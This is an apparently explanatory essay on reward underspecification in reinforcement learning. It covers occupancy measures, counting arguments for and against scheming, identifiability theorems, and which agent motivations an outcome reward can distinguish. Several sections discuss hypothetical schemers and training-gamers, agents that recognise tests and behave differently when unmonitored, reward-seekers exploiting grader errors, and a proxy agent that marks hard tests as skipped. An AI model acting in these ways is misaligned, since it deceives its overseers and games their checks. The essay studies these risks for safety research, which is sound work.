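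A policy's expected return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because choosing differently in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others. The function becomes linear, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains, if one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define this description, the occupancy measure, as

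η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For each time step t, take the probability that the agent is in state s and chooses action a, discount it by γᵗ, and add up the results. When the reward depends on the state and action, the average reward at step t is the sum of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) over all states and actions. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the key fact by swapping the order of the two sums, which discounting permits because it makes the total converge:

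expected return = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a).

The return is therefore a weighted sum of occupancies, with the rewards as weights. This also holds for fixed-length episodes, for which *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a separate set of occupancies for each time step.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for each state

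Σₐ η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ η(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, an occupancy measure has 40 numbers and must satisfy 10 of these equations, which leaves 30 dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues show that the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and that its corners all come from deterministic policies. The solid fills all 30 dimensions if the agent can reach every state.

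Requiring a particular return c adds one more linear equation, Σ η(s, a) R(s, a) = c, which cuts a flat slice through the solid. Unless every policy earns the same return, the slice has 29 dimensions for any c strictly between the lowest and highest returns. Knowing the exact return therefore removes only one of the 30 dimensions, whereas knowing the whole policy fixed 30 of the 40 numbers in the reward.

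The two rooms from the earlier example are simple enough to solve completely. Suppose the agent starts in room 1, earns 1 for each step it spends in room 2 and nothing in room 1, and γ is 0.9. Let p be the probability that it moves when it is in room 1, and q the probability that it stays when it is in room 2. The equations then give

expected return = 9p / (1 + 0.9p − 0.9q).

The return is 5 whenever p + q = 10/9. One such policy always leaves room 1 but stays in room 2 only one time in nine, so it goes back and forth throughout the episode. Another leaves room 1 only one time in nine and never leaves room 2. The discounted number of moves is about 9.4 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second, which would be a large difference to developers who also cared about how much the agent moves but left this out of the reward.

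Any two policies with the same return are connected by a continuous path of policies that all have that return. This is because a weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and dividing η(s, a) by its total over actions in state s gives a policy that produces it.

### What stays free at the highest return

In the two rooms, only p = q = 1 earns the maximum of 9. In general, the highest return narrows the possibilities far more than a middling one, because the best occupancy measures lie on the boundary of the solid. If every state the agent visits has a single best action, only one occupancy measure is optimal, and it is a corner of the solid.

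Optimal policies can still differ where several actions tie for best. A visited state with k tied actions adds k − 1 dimensions, since the agent can choose among them in any proportion. The agent can also behave in any way in states it never visits. If the best policy in the 10-state environment visits only 6 states, its 3 free probabilities in each of the other 4 can take any value, which gives 12 dimensions of policies with identical occupancies. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an optimal agent would act well in those states too, but an average score gives no evidence that it would.

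If a language model's reward is binary, its expected return on an issue is the total probability of the runs that end in a passing patch. Moving probability from one passing run to another doesn't change that total, so many policies have the same expected return. If the environment is deterministic and M different runs pass, the policies with a perfect score on that issue form a set with M − 1 dimensions. M is enormous because runs with any difference in their code or written reasoning count separately.

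Fewer policies earn higher scores, but those that do can be worse by the standard the developers care about. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments by optimising, with increasing strength, a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return at full strength was below its earlier peak. Their explanation is that stronger optimisation pushes the policy along the boundary of the solid towards the corner that is best for the proxy, and the last part of this route can lead away from the corners that are good for the true reward.

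### Counting perfect scores

Deterministic policies can be counted exactly. For example, a model might train on 10 multiple-choice prompts with 4 possible answers each. The grader accepts 2 of the 4 answers, the one the developers intended and one that exploits a flaw in the grader. After training, the model also meets 5 new prompts, each with 4 possible answers, one of them intended. A deterministic policy is a list of 15 answers, one per prompt, so there are 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824 possible policies.

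A policy with a perfect score can give 2 different answers on each training prompt and 4 on each unseen one, so there are 2¹⁰ × 4⁵ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such policies. Only 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) of them gives the intended answer on all 5 unseen prompts, and exactly one gives it on all 15 prompts.

Specifying one policy out of 2³⁰ takes 30 bits, or 30 yes-or-no choices. A perfect score settles 10 of them. Another 10 determine which accepted answer the model gives to each training prompt, and the developers could settle those by fixing the grader. The last 10 concern the unseen prompts. Neither a better grader nor more training prompts would settle them, because in this count the answer to each prompt is independent of the others. Policies with perfect scores get 1.25 of the 5 unseen prompts right on average, the same as random guessing.

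Even more policies can earn an imperfect score. About 264 million score exactly 5 out of 10, which is 252 times as many as score 10. Policies that choose at random follow the same pattern as the slices. They have 3 free probabilities per prompt, or 45 in all. Fixing the average score at any value strictly between 0 and 1 leaves 44 dimensions. A perfect score leaves 25, with 10 from the tied answers and 15 from the unseen prompts.

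### Scores that are nearly equal

In practice nobody knows a policy's expected return exactly. Developers estimate it from a limited number of episodes, so they cannot distinguish policies whose returns are merely close. Suppose two policies have success rates p₁ and p₂, and a developer tests whether they differ. The usual approximation for the number of episodes needed per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

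The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For success rates of 80% and 81%, the first factor is about 7.85 and the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1539, so n is about 24,600.

| Success rates | Episodes needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 |
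| 80% and 81% | about 24,600 |
| 80% and 80.5% | about 99,500 |
| 80% and 80.1% | about 2.5 million |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many episodes. With 500 episodes per policy, the smallest improvement over 80% that the test would detect four times out of five is about 6.6 percentage points. The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. Running both policies on the same tasks can reduce the number of episodes needed, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

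A difference in reward too small for a developer to measure may still affect training. Suppose a reward-seeker wastes some effort thinking about its grader and so fails one more task in a thousand than an otherwise identical agent. Detecting this difference would take millions of episodes. But the average direction of the training updates depends on the true difference, however noisy each update is, so the small disadvantage could add up over a long enough run.

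### The counting argument for scheming

These numbers count policies, not motivations. An agent that wants working software could write the same repair in thousands of ways, so many policies can come from one motivation. Different motivations can also lead to the same policy, and networks that behave alike can differ internally. Even if we know that a million policies earn perfect scores, we therefore can't directly infer how many of them belong to agents with bad aims.

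Carlsmith counts goals instead. His argument concerns schemers, the training-gamers that seek power, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, something that closely goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything over the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because earning reward now serves all of these goals.
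3. So more of the possible high-scoring agents are schemers than not.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming works, for instance that scoring well protects an agent's goal from modification. It also requires goals that reach beyond the current episode, which training does not directly reward. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. A model that cares only that someone eventually solves the problem might spend the time writing a letter urging the world to work on it, and training would penalise that.

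Carlsmith calls the move from the third step to the fourth the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It treats training as if it picked at random among individual models, when training might favour a whole class of them. His analogy is a man called Bob choosing a restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio is a poor guide to his choice if he prefers Mexican food. Training could also overcome a huge ratio. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, and each step of training could halve the candidates, 100 steps would be enough. Carlsmith informally estimates that training a very large model might take more than a million steps.

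Carlsmith instead gives weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a high-scoring AI to be a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He wouldn't give the same weight to an AI that earns reward to get its designers raises, because so few goals lead to that. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, but also says that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of counting. His report puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, for AIs that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme and that developers train with ordinary methods.

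### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning falsely implies that training nearly always produces networks that overfit, meaning that they fit their training data but fail on new data. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen.

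They do the calculation for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to each pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. Almost none of the functions that get all 992 right get even half of the remaining problems right, yet networks trained on this task do learn to add. This is the same calculation as the one for the 15 prompts, and it has the same defect of treating the answer to each unseen problem as unrelated to the answers in training.

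Belrose and Pope also rule out the explanation that networks are unable to represent the bad functions. They cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy and did no better than chance on new data. Many had parameter values close to those that ordinary training finds. In the example that Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

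They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

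The 15 prompts have the same problem. If the 1,048,576 policies with perfect scores are equally likely, the probability of the intended answers on the unseen prompts is 1/1,024. If the four motivations from the coding example are equally likely instead, it is at least 1/4, assuming an intent-aligned agent would answer correctly. The scores don't favour one way of dividing the possibilities over the other.

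Belrose and Pope go further and question whether an AI has a definite goal to count. They see goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, since in the frog's environment the two catch equally many flies. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution did not have to favour one aim over the other, and neither does training, which only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That answer holds only for situations like those in training, since elsewhere some small black dots may not be flies and the two aims could lead to different behaviour.

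Their conclusion is that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who uses a counting argument himself to argue that AI could become deceptive, gives the most technical reply in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argues that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count the ways of computing them, because those are what a learning process searches over, and a simple function can be computed in far more ways than a complicated one.

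Suppose every candidate is a program of N bits. If a function needs only k of them, the remaining N − k can hold anything, so at least 2^(N−k) programs compute it. Another participant gives the example of a network with one megabyte of memory, or about 8 million bits. A table that memorises the training data might fill half of it, leaving about 4 million bits free, while a short general rule leaves nearly all of them free. Programs that use the general rule therefore outnumber those that use the table by a factor of roughly 2^(4 million). So this count predicts that networks will generalise, and the overfitting example doesn't refute it.

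The dispute is then about simplicity. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. Defenders of the argument say that "pursue some long-term goal", with the goal left to chance, is a short instruction that leaves many bits free, whereas a particular goal such as helpfulness has to be spelled out. Critics answer that deception takes extra computation, because the agent must track both its real aim and the story it presents, and that networks can do only a limited amount of computation. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue that it could avoid being caught.

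Nobody in the exchange could show that either measure of simplicity matches what training does. Hubinger said he had no airtight argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and one of the essay's authors saw no reason to expect reasoning about abstract programs to apply to them.

The 2026 post falls between the two sides, accepting that counting gives some evidence but holding that this evidence weakens as the count reflects less of how developers train these systems. A reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any reasonable space of goals. The reply used an analogy from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The size of the fraction is therefore a poor guide to the outcome when one doesn't know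 how the selection works.

### What has to choose among equal scores

No one disputes that the set of equally rewarded policies is large. The deliberately bad networks in Goldstein's experiments belong to such a set, and training could in principle have ended at one of them. If two policies have exactly the same expected return, the reward cannot explain why training ends at one rather than the other. In the 15-prompt example, reward supplies 10 of the 30 bits, and the other 20 must come from the network's design, its starting parameters, the order of training or chance. Researchers call the systematic part of these influences an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

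Carlsmith points to an experimental result that shows such a tendency. In epoch-wise double descent, a network trains until it makes no errors on its training data, but it then does badly on new data. With more training, it does better on new data, even though its training error was already zero. Many networks fit the training data perfectly, and longer training somehow reaches a better one.

Belrose and Pope take such evidence to mean that deep learning is biased towards networks that generalise the way people want. One reply on the Alignment Forum calls this misleading because the biases almost certainly have nothing to do with human wishes as such. People have become fairly good at guessing what a network will learn from given data, and they collect more data when they guess wrong.

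Good performance on new data also doesn't show which of these motivations a policy has. A network that memorised its 992 sums will fail on sums it hasn't seen, but a schemer that can add will answer the new ones correctly, because wrong answers would put its plans at risk.

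## What behaviour in training implies for new situations

In the count of the 15 prompts, a policy's answer to each prompt was independent of its other answers, but real agents are more coherent. A coding agent that wants working software in training will presumably still want it on a new project, and will keep its beliefs about how software works. If an observer assumes this much coherence, the agent's behaviour in training limits what it can do elsewhere, but often by surprisingly little.

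### The same goal in a changed environment

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's individual results but keeps the action's average reward the same, so it does not affect behaviour unless the probabilities of those results change.

Take the flaky test again, which passes half the time whatever the agent does. Let x be the agent's reward for a pass and y its reward for a failure. Suppose the observer has worked out that running the test is worth 0.5 to the agent on average, so x + y = 1. A colleague then changes the test so that it passes 60% of the time.

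| Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure | Average when the test passes 50% of the time | Average when it passes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 498 | −497 | 0.5 | 100 |
| −502 | 503 | 0.5 | −100 |

In training, agents with these three goals behave identically. After the change, one is slightly more inclined to run the test, one may abandon everything else to run it, and one will try very hard to avoid it.

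Let τ₁(s, a) be the probabilities of the next states after action a in state s in the training environment, and τ₂(s, a) the probabilities in the new one. Take any reward function R₁ and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a reward function R₂ that no behaviour in training can distinguish from R₁, but whose average reward in the new environment is L(s, a) wherever τ₁(s, a) and τ₂(s, a) differ.

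The proof is short. For each state and action, R₂ consists of one number for each next state, and these numbers have to satisfy two linear equations:

- averaged with the probabilities τ₁(s, a), they equal the average of R₁;
- averaged with the probabilities τ₂(s, a), they equal L(s, a).

Two such equations can conflict only if one set of probabilities is a multiple of the other. Since each set adds up to 1, that happens only when the two sets are identical. A solution therefore exists wherever the probabilities have changed.

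If the change alters the consequences of every action in every state, an observer who knows the training behaviour perfectly still cannot rule out any policy in the new environment, because L could reward exactly the actions that policy takes. If an action's consequences stay the same, its average reward also stays the same, but the agent may still choose differently in that state because it expects different outcomes later.

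Skalse and Abate show that a small change in the environment can cause a large error. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in only one state, some of the rewards that fit the behaviour are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next, because potential shaping is harmless only at the discount factor it was designed for.

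In the flaky test example, the average can still jump to 100 if the pass rate rises only from 50% to 50.1%, but the reward for a pass then has to be 49,750.5. Smaller changes in the pass rate need more extreme rewards to produce the same jump. An observer who assumes that no result is worth more than 10 or less than −10 to the agent can conclude that the rise from 50% to 60% changes the average by at most 0.1 × 20 = 2. That assumption is sensible for most agents, but the observer can't infer it from the behaviour.

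### Goals that do not depend on results

The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, each pair has a single reward, and there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction usually matters little to someone writing down a task, who can always add extra states to represent the results. It matters more to someone inferring a goal, who may have no data about those extra states. For example, an agent that wants a test to pass cares about the result of running it, which the restriction excludes from the reward.

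The restriction also leaves some ambiguity. Suppose an agent in a corridor can take the left door to a workshop or the right door to an empty room. The episode ends one step later, and γ is 0.9. One goal gives a reward of 1 for being in the workshop, and another gives 0.9 for going through the left door. Both make the left door worth 0.9 and the right door worth 0, so the agent behaves the same way with either. If the two rooms swap places, an agent with the workshop goal goes right, while an agent with the door goal still goes left.

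The observer can rule out more here than under the theorem. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, only the 10 numbers of potential shaping remain undetermined, whereas the theorem would allow any average for up to 40 state-action pairs. But 10 undetermined numbers are still enough to hide whether the agent wants to reach a place or a door.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Skalse and colleagues assume that everyone, including the agent, knows how the environment works, and that only the goal is uncertain. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise but not what it believes about cause and effect.

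Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each set by a fixed function of some of the others and of hidden random factors. The variables include the agent's decision d, the context c that it can see when it decides, and its utility Y, a number between 0 and 1 such as the training signal. To predict what would happen if an outside intervention forced a variable Z to take the value z, one replaces the function that normally sets Z with z. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected Y according to its model. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the system's choices fit such a model, not that the system literally contains one.

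The central assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision, its model gives the correct joint probabilities of all the variables there. A grounded agent is right about what follows from each decision in training, which is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error. It may still be wrong about why those things follow, or the observer may be unable to tell what it believes the reasons are. The observer sees the same probabilities, which requires the agent to have tried every decision at least occasionally.

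Suppose the situation changes and the observer wants to predict the agent's choice. The preference gap between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility in the new situation, according to the agent's own model. It lies between −1 and 1. The observer can rule out a decision if one alternative has a positive gap over it in every causal model that fits the training data. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

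### The two treatments

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure, which also influences the disease, is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The developers are considering using the AI for patients who also take a second drug that always sets blood pressure to 1. Models A and B below are two sets of beliefs that the AI might hold. Each entry gives the result of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

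| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Results in training | Results with the second drug, model A | Results with the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |

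Both models fit every observation from training, where treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Their predictions differ for the other three types, because training included no such patient with a blood pressure of 1. Under model A, treatment 1 will work for 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. Under model B, treatment 0 will work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0, although the two AIs were indistinguishable in training.

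The bounds follow from the same table. The results are known for types 1 and 4, which make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types, which adds 0.4 to its success rate, and treatment 0 works for one of them, which adds 0.2. The other 60% of patients could all recover or all fail to recover under either treatment. So with the second drug, the AI could believe that the success rate is anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0.

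The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The training data are still informative, since both bounds would be −1 without them. They also slightly favour treatment 1, in the sense that the AI could prefer it by up to 0.8 but treatment 0 by at most 0.4.

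### When an observer can rule out an action

The general condition in Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. For each decision d, let

- k be the probability, in training, of seeing the context c together with Z = z;
- g be k times the average utility in those cases;
- u be the probability that Z had some other value, so that the data do not show what would happen if it were forced to z.

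In the worst case for d, all the unknown cases turn up in the context c and give a utility of 0, so the expected utility is g/(k + u). In the best case they all give 1, and it is (g + u)/(k + u). The observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when, for some other decision d,

g/(k + u) for d − (g + u)/(k + u) for d* > 0.

The strong part of the theorem is the word "exactly", which means that if no alternative satisfies the inequality, there is always a pair of causal models like A and B that fit everything the observer saw, with d* worse than the alternative in one and better in the other.

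The condition is demanding. Let p be the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z. When the agent sees no context and its decision does not affect Z, the condition is that the better decision's advantage in average utility, within the cases where Z = z, exceeds (1 − p)/p.

| Share of training cases that already had Z = z | Advantage needed to rule out the other decision |
|---|---|
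| 50% or less | impossible |
| 60% | more than 0.67 |
| 75% | more than 0.33 |
| 90% | more than 0.11 |
| 99% | more than 0.01 |

In the medical example, the share is 40%, so no results for the two treatments could have settled the question. If blood pressure had been 1 for 90% of the patients in training, and the treatments had worked for them at the same rates as for types 1 and 4 (100% and 50%), the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. So training behaviour can rule out an action in a new situation if the main change is that something already common in training now happens every time.

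Bellot and colleagues also show that the bounds tighten if the agent is grounded in several environments, for example when earlier experiments fixed some of the variables that the new situation fixes. The bounds also tighten if the observer can assume something about the causes. Suppose no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI knows this. Patients whose blood pressure the drug sets to 1 will then respond like patients who had that blood pressure anyway. Treatment 1 will work for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the observer can be certain that the AI will choose treatment 1.

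Weaker assumptions loosen the bounds. For the medical AI, Bellot and colleagues calculate the following values, where −1 means that the training behaviour gives no information about that preference.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap for treatment 1 | Lowest gap for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its goal is the recorded outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
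| The AI has its own standard of success, met in at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI has its own standard of success, with no known link to the record | −1 | −1 |
| The AI knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for the four coding agents. These agents have different goals, so an observer trying to tell them apart cannot assume that their goal is the recorded reward. The bounds are informative only if the observer assumes some relation between an agent's own standard and the reward, and only to the extent that this assumption is right.

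### Agents that can recognise a test

A new situation may also differ from training in a way that lets the agent infer that nobody is checking. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies this case, where an agent's behaviour may depend on signals that distinguish a test from ordinary use, such as the formatting of a prompt.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes the agent in a finite set of interactions, that some of the possible policies respond to the signals, and that two policies act alike in every interaction the test could contain but differently in some others. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can tell those two policies apart, so passing it shows only that the agent has one of the policies that behave this way under test.

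To find the probability of a test record, the proof multiplies the probabilities of the evaluator's questions, the signals and the agent's responses. These probabilities are the same for both policies, so every record is equally likely under both.

This follows almost directly from the third assumption, that the policies are identical wherever the evaluator looks. The proof does not require the agent to recognise tests, since a network that adds every tested pair of numbers correctly but gets an untested pair wrong also satisfies this assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not claim that testing is useless or that agents that pass tests are deceptive.

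If developers draw 1,000 situations at random from those the agent will meet in use, and it handles all of them properly, they can be 95% confident that it will fail in fewer than about 0.3% of cases, whatever its policy and however it generalises. But if the situations carry any mark by which the agent could recognise them as tests, they are no longer a random sample of what it will meet, and the calculation does not apply. Adding more tests with the same mark doesn't fix this.

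Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound on how differently an agent can behave in tests and in use. Let Z now be everything the agent can observe, and let R be either "test" or "use", each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the observations reveal about which it is, and it is 0 if they reveal nothing. Since the agent can learn about R only through Z, its actions cannot depend on R more strongly than Z does. If V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of action, then

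V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)).

Suppose the agent's only clue correctly distinguishes tests from use 55% of the time. I(Z; R) is then about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), and V is at most 0.1, so the agent can be up to 10 percentage points more likely to do something harmful in use than in tests. That limit is useful for ordinary errors but weak for an action that should never happen. A real deployment usually gives the agent much more information than this, through longer projects, real users and real consequences.

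### What inductive bias has to settle

All these theorems describe what is possible, but real networks do not generalise arbitrarily. For instance, the networks that learned addition from 992 examples got new sums right. An agent that values a passing test at 498 and a failing one at −497 fits the behaviour equally well, but nobody has given a reason why training would produce it. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues point out that if the states an agent can reach in the new environment are very different, the reward an algorithm infers depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

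The reply is convincing against strange alternatives but much less convincing against simple ones. "Go to the workshop" and "go through the left door" are both short, natural goals, and a general preference for simplicity does not obviously favour the one the developers intended. The same is true of "write working code" and "get a high score". Which of these goals a network learns is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it by training small agents on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

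Simplicity may not count against policies that behave differently under test, even though they need some way of recognising tests and a second way of behaving. Santos-Grueiro points out that ordinary fine-tuning on a modest amount of data taught a small language model to switch its behaviour on an explicit signal. The training deliberately rewarded the switch, so this shows that networks can learn such policies, not that training tends to favour them. A training-gamer also wouldn't need a separate rule for tests, because its one goal produces both kinds of behaviour, depending on whether it believes training can still modify it.

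Networks' track record on new data comes from situations in which somebody was checking the answers. This is no reason to doubt a network that adds numbers, since nothing suggests that it could tell a checked sum from an unchecked one. But if an agent can tell when it is being checked, good generalisation across many tests is evidence about how it will handle further tests. Those results are evidence about unmonitored use only if the agent would act the same way whether or not it is monitored.

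## Which motivations an outcome reward can and cannot tell apart

An agent can conceal its motives by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Even without concealment, two motives can earn the same rewards if they lead to the same results.

### Equal results earn equal rewards

Let the result, o, be everything the grader receives from an episode. For a coding agent, this is the final patch and the list of tests that it passes and fails. Let x be a training input, such as an issue, and D(x) its share of the training distribution. A policy π produces each result with some probability P_π(o|x), and the grader turns the input and the result into a reward r(x, o). The expected return is then

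J(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σₒ P_π(o|x) r(x, o).

This formula depends on the policy only through P_π(o|x). So two policies that give every result the same probability on every training input have the same expected return, whatever the reward function r.

This also holds for a grader that makes random mistakes. If the grader gives reward ρ with probability G(ρ|x, o), the policy earns ρ on input x with probability Σₒ P_π(o|x) G(ρ|x, o), which again depends on the policy only through P_π.

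The converse is also true. If policy π₁ produces some result more often than π₂ on a training input, then a reward function that assigns 1 to that result on that input and 0 otherwise gives π₁ a higher return. So two policies have the same return under every possible outcome reward exactly when they produce the same distribution of results on every training input.

A given reward function usually distinguishes fewer policies than that. For instance, a pass-or-fail reward ignores differences in coding style that another grader might score. If the grader reads the agent's written reasoning, that reasoning becomes part of the result, so the theorem covers only agents that also write the same reasoning.

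The theorem is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' proposition on derived evidence, which states that we cannot learn more about a goal from a score than from the behaviour that was scored.

In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) state a version of the theorem for whole runs. If two policies produce the same distribution of runs in the episodes that developers score, any training objective computed from those runs has the same value for both. They add that every update computed from such data is also the same, although two networks that act identically can still respond differently to the same data.

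### Four agents under five conditions

We can see which motives the theorem covers by returning to the four coding agents and assuming they are equally skilled. The proxy-pursuer still adds skip markers to difficult tests. Except where noted in the table, the grader now counts a skipped test as a failure. Each entry in the table is the reward on the affected issues.

| Condition | Intent-aligned | Reward-seeker | Training-gamer | Proxy-pursuer | Selection favours |
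|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader is correct and the agents know what earns reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 where it skips a test | the three that repair the code, equally |
| The grader is wrong and the agents can exploit the error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 if its habit fits the error | agents that exploit the error |
| The agent is mistaken about what earns reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | no change | the intent-aligned agent |
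| The agent wrongly believes that nobody is grading | 1 | 1 if it acts as if graded anyway, otherwise lower | 0 if it acts on its other aim | no change | the intent-aligned agent |
| Reasoning about the grader uses up limited steps | 1 | sometimes 0 | sometimes 0 | no change | the intent-aligned agent |

When the grader is correct and predictable, the theorem applies to the intent-aligned agent, the reward-seeker and the training-gamer, as long as they submit the same repairs with the same probabilities.

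The reward-seeker and the training-gamer also choose the same action when the grader is wrong, as long as both believe it is scoring them. Suppose the training-gamer thinks its other aim will survive with probability a if it passes and b if it fails, where a > b. An action that passes with probability p then preserves the aim with probability b + p(a − b), which is highest when p is highest. The training-gamer therefore picks the same action as an agent that only wants to pass.

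Partial credit could separate a reward-seeker from a training-gamer. Suppose one approach always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The reward-seeker prefers the gamble, which averages 0.8. A training-gamer that believes training won't change its goal if it scores at least 0.7 prefers the certain 0.7. The reward-seeker would then average 0.1 more reward per episode, so training would favour it.

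Both of them can lose reward by misunderstanding the grader. If they wrongly believe that it rewards the shortest patch, they may submit incomplete repairs, while the intent-aligned agent repairs the fault whatever it believes about the grader. Researchers can also create such false beliefs on purpose, which is how Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking. In ordinary training the disadvantage may not last. Højmark and colleagues note that any model can be wrong about its target and that continued training typically reduces such errors. Once the reward-seeker has learned what the grader rewards, it earns as much as the intent-aligned agent.

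An agent that wrongly believes nobody is grading it may lose reward by easing off. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes two ways a reward-seeker could respond to such a belief. A "conditioning" reward-seeker plans for whatever chance remains that it is in training, so it acts as though it is, however strong the evidence against this. A "non-conditioning" one gives its other motivations more influence as it becomes more confident that training is over. The conditioning type earns more reward in training because it never eases off by mistake. But the pressure towards it may be weak if the agent never becomes as confident during training that training is over as it will be in real use.

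Reasoning about the grader can reduce an agent's reward if the agent has a limited number of steps. The training-gamer has the most to work out, since it must also check that earning reward still serves its other aim. But Redwood Research points out that an agent can store most of the conclusions instead of reasoning through them every time, and behave as though it wanted reward. It could then lose almost no reward.

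### Errors and omissions by the grader

The intent-aligned agent loses more reward when wrong tests are more common. If 5 of every 100 issues have a test that requires incorrect output, an otherwise perfect intent-aligned agent earns 0.95 on average and an otherwise perfect reward-seeker earns 1, so training favours the reward-seeker by 0.05 per episode. Developers can reduce the intent-aligned agent's disadvantage by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

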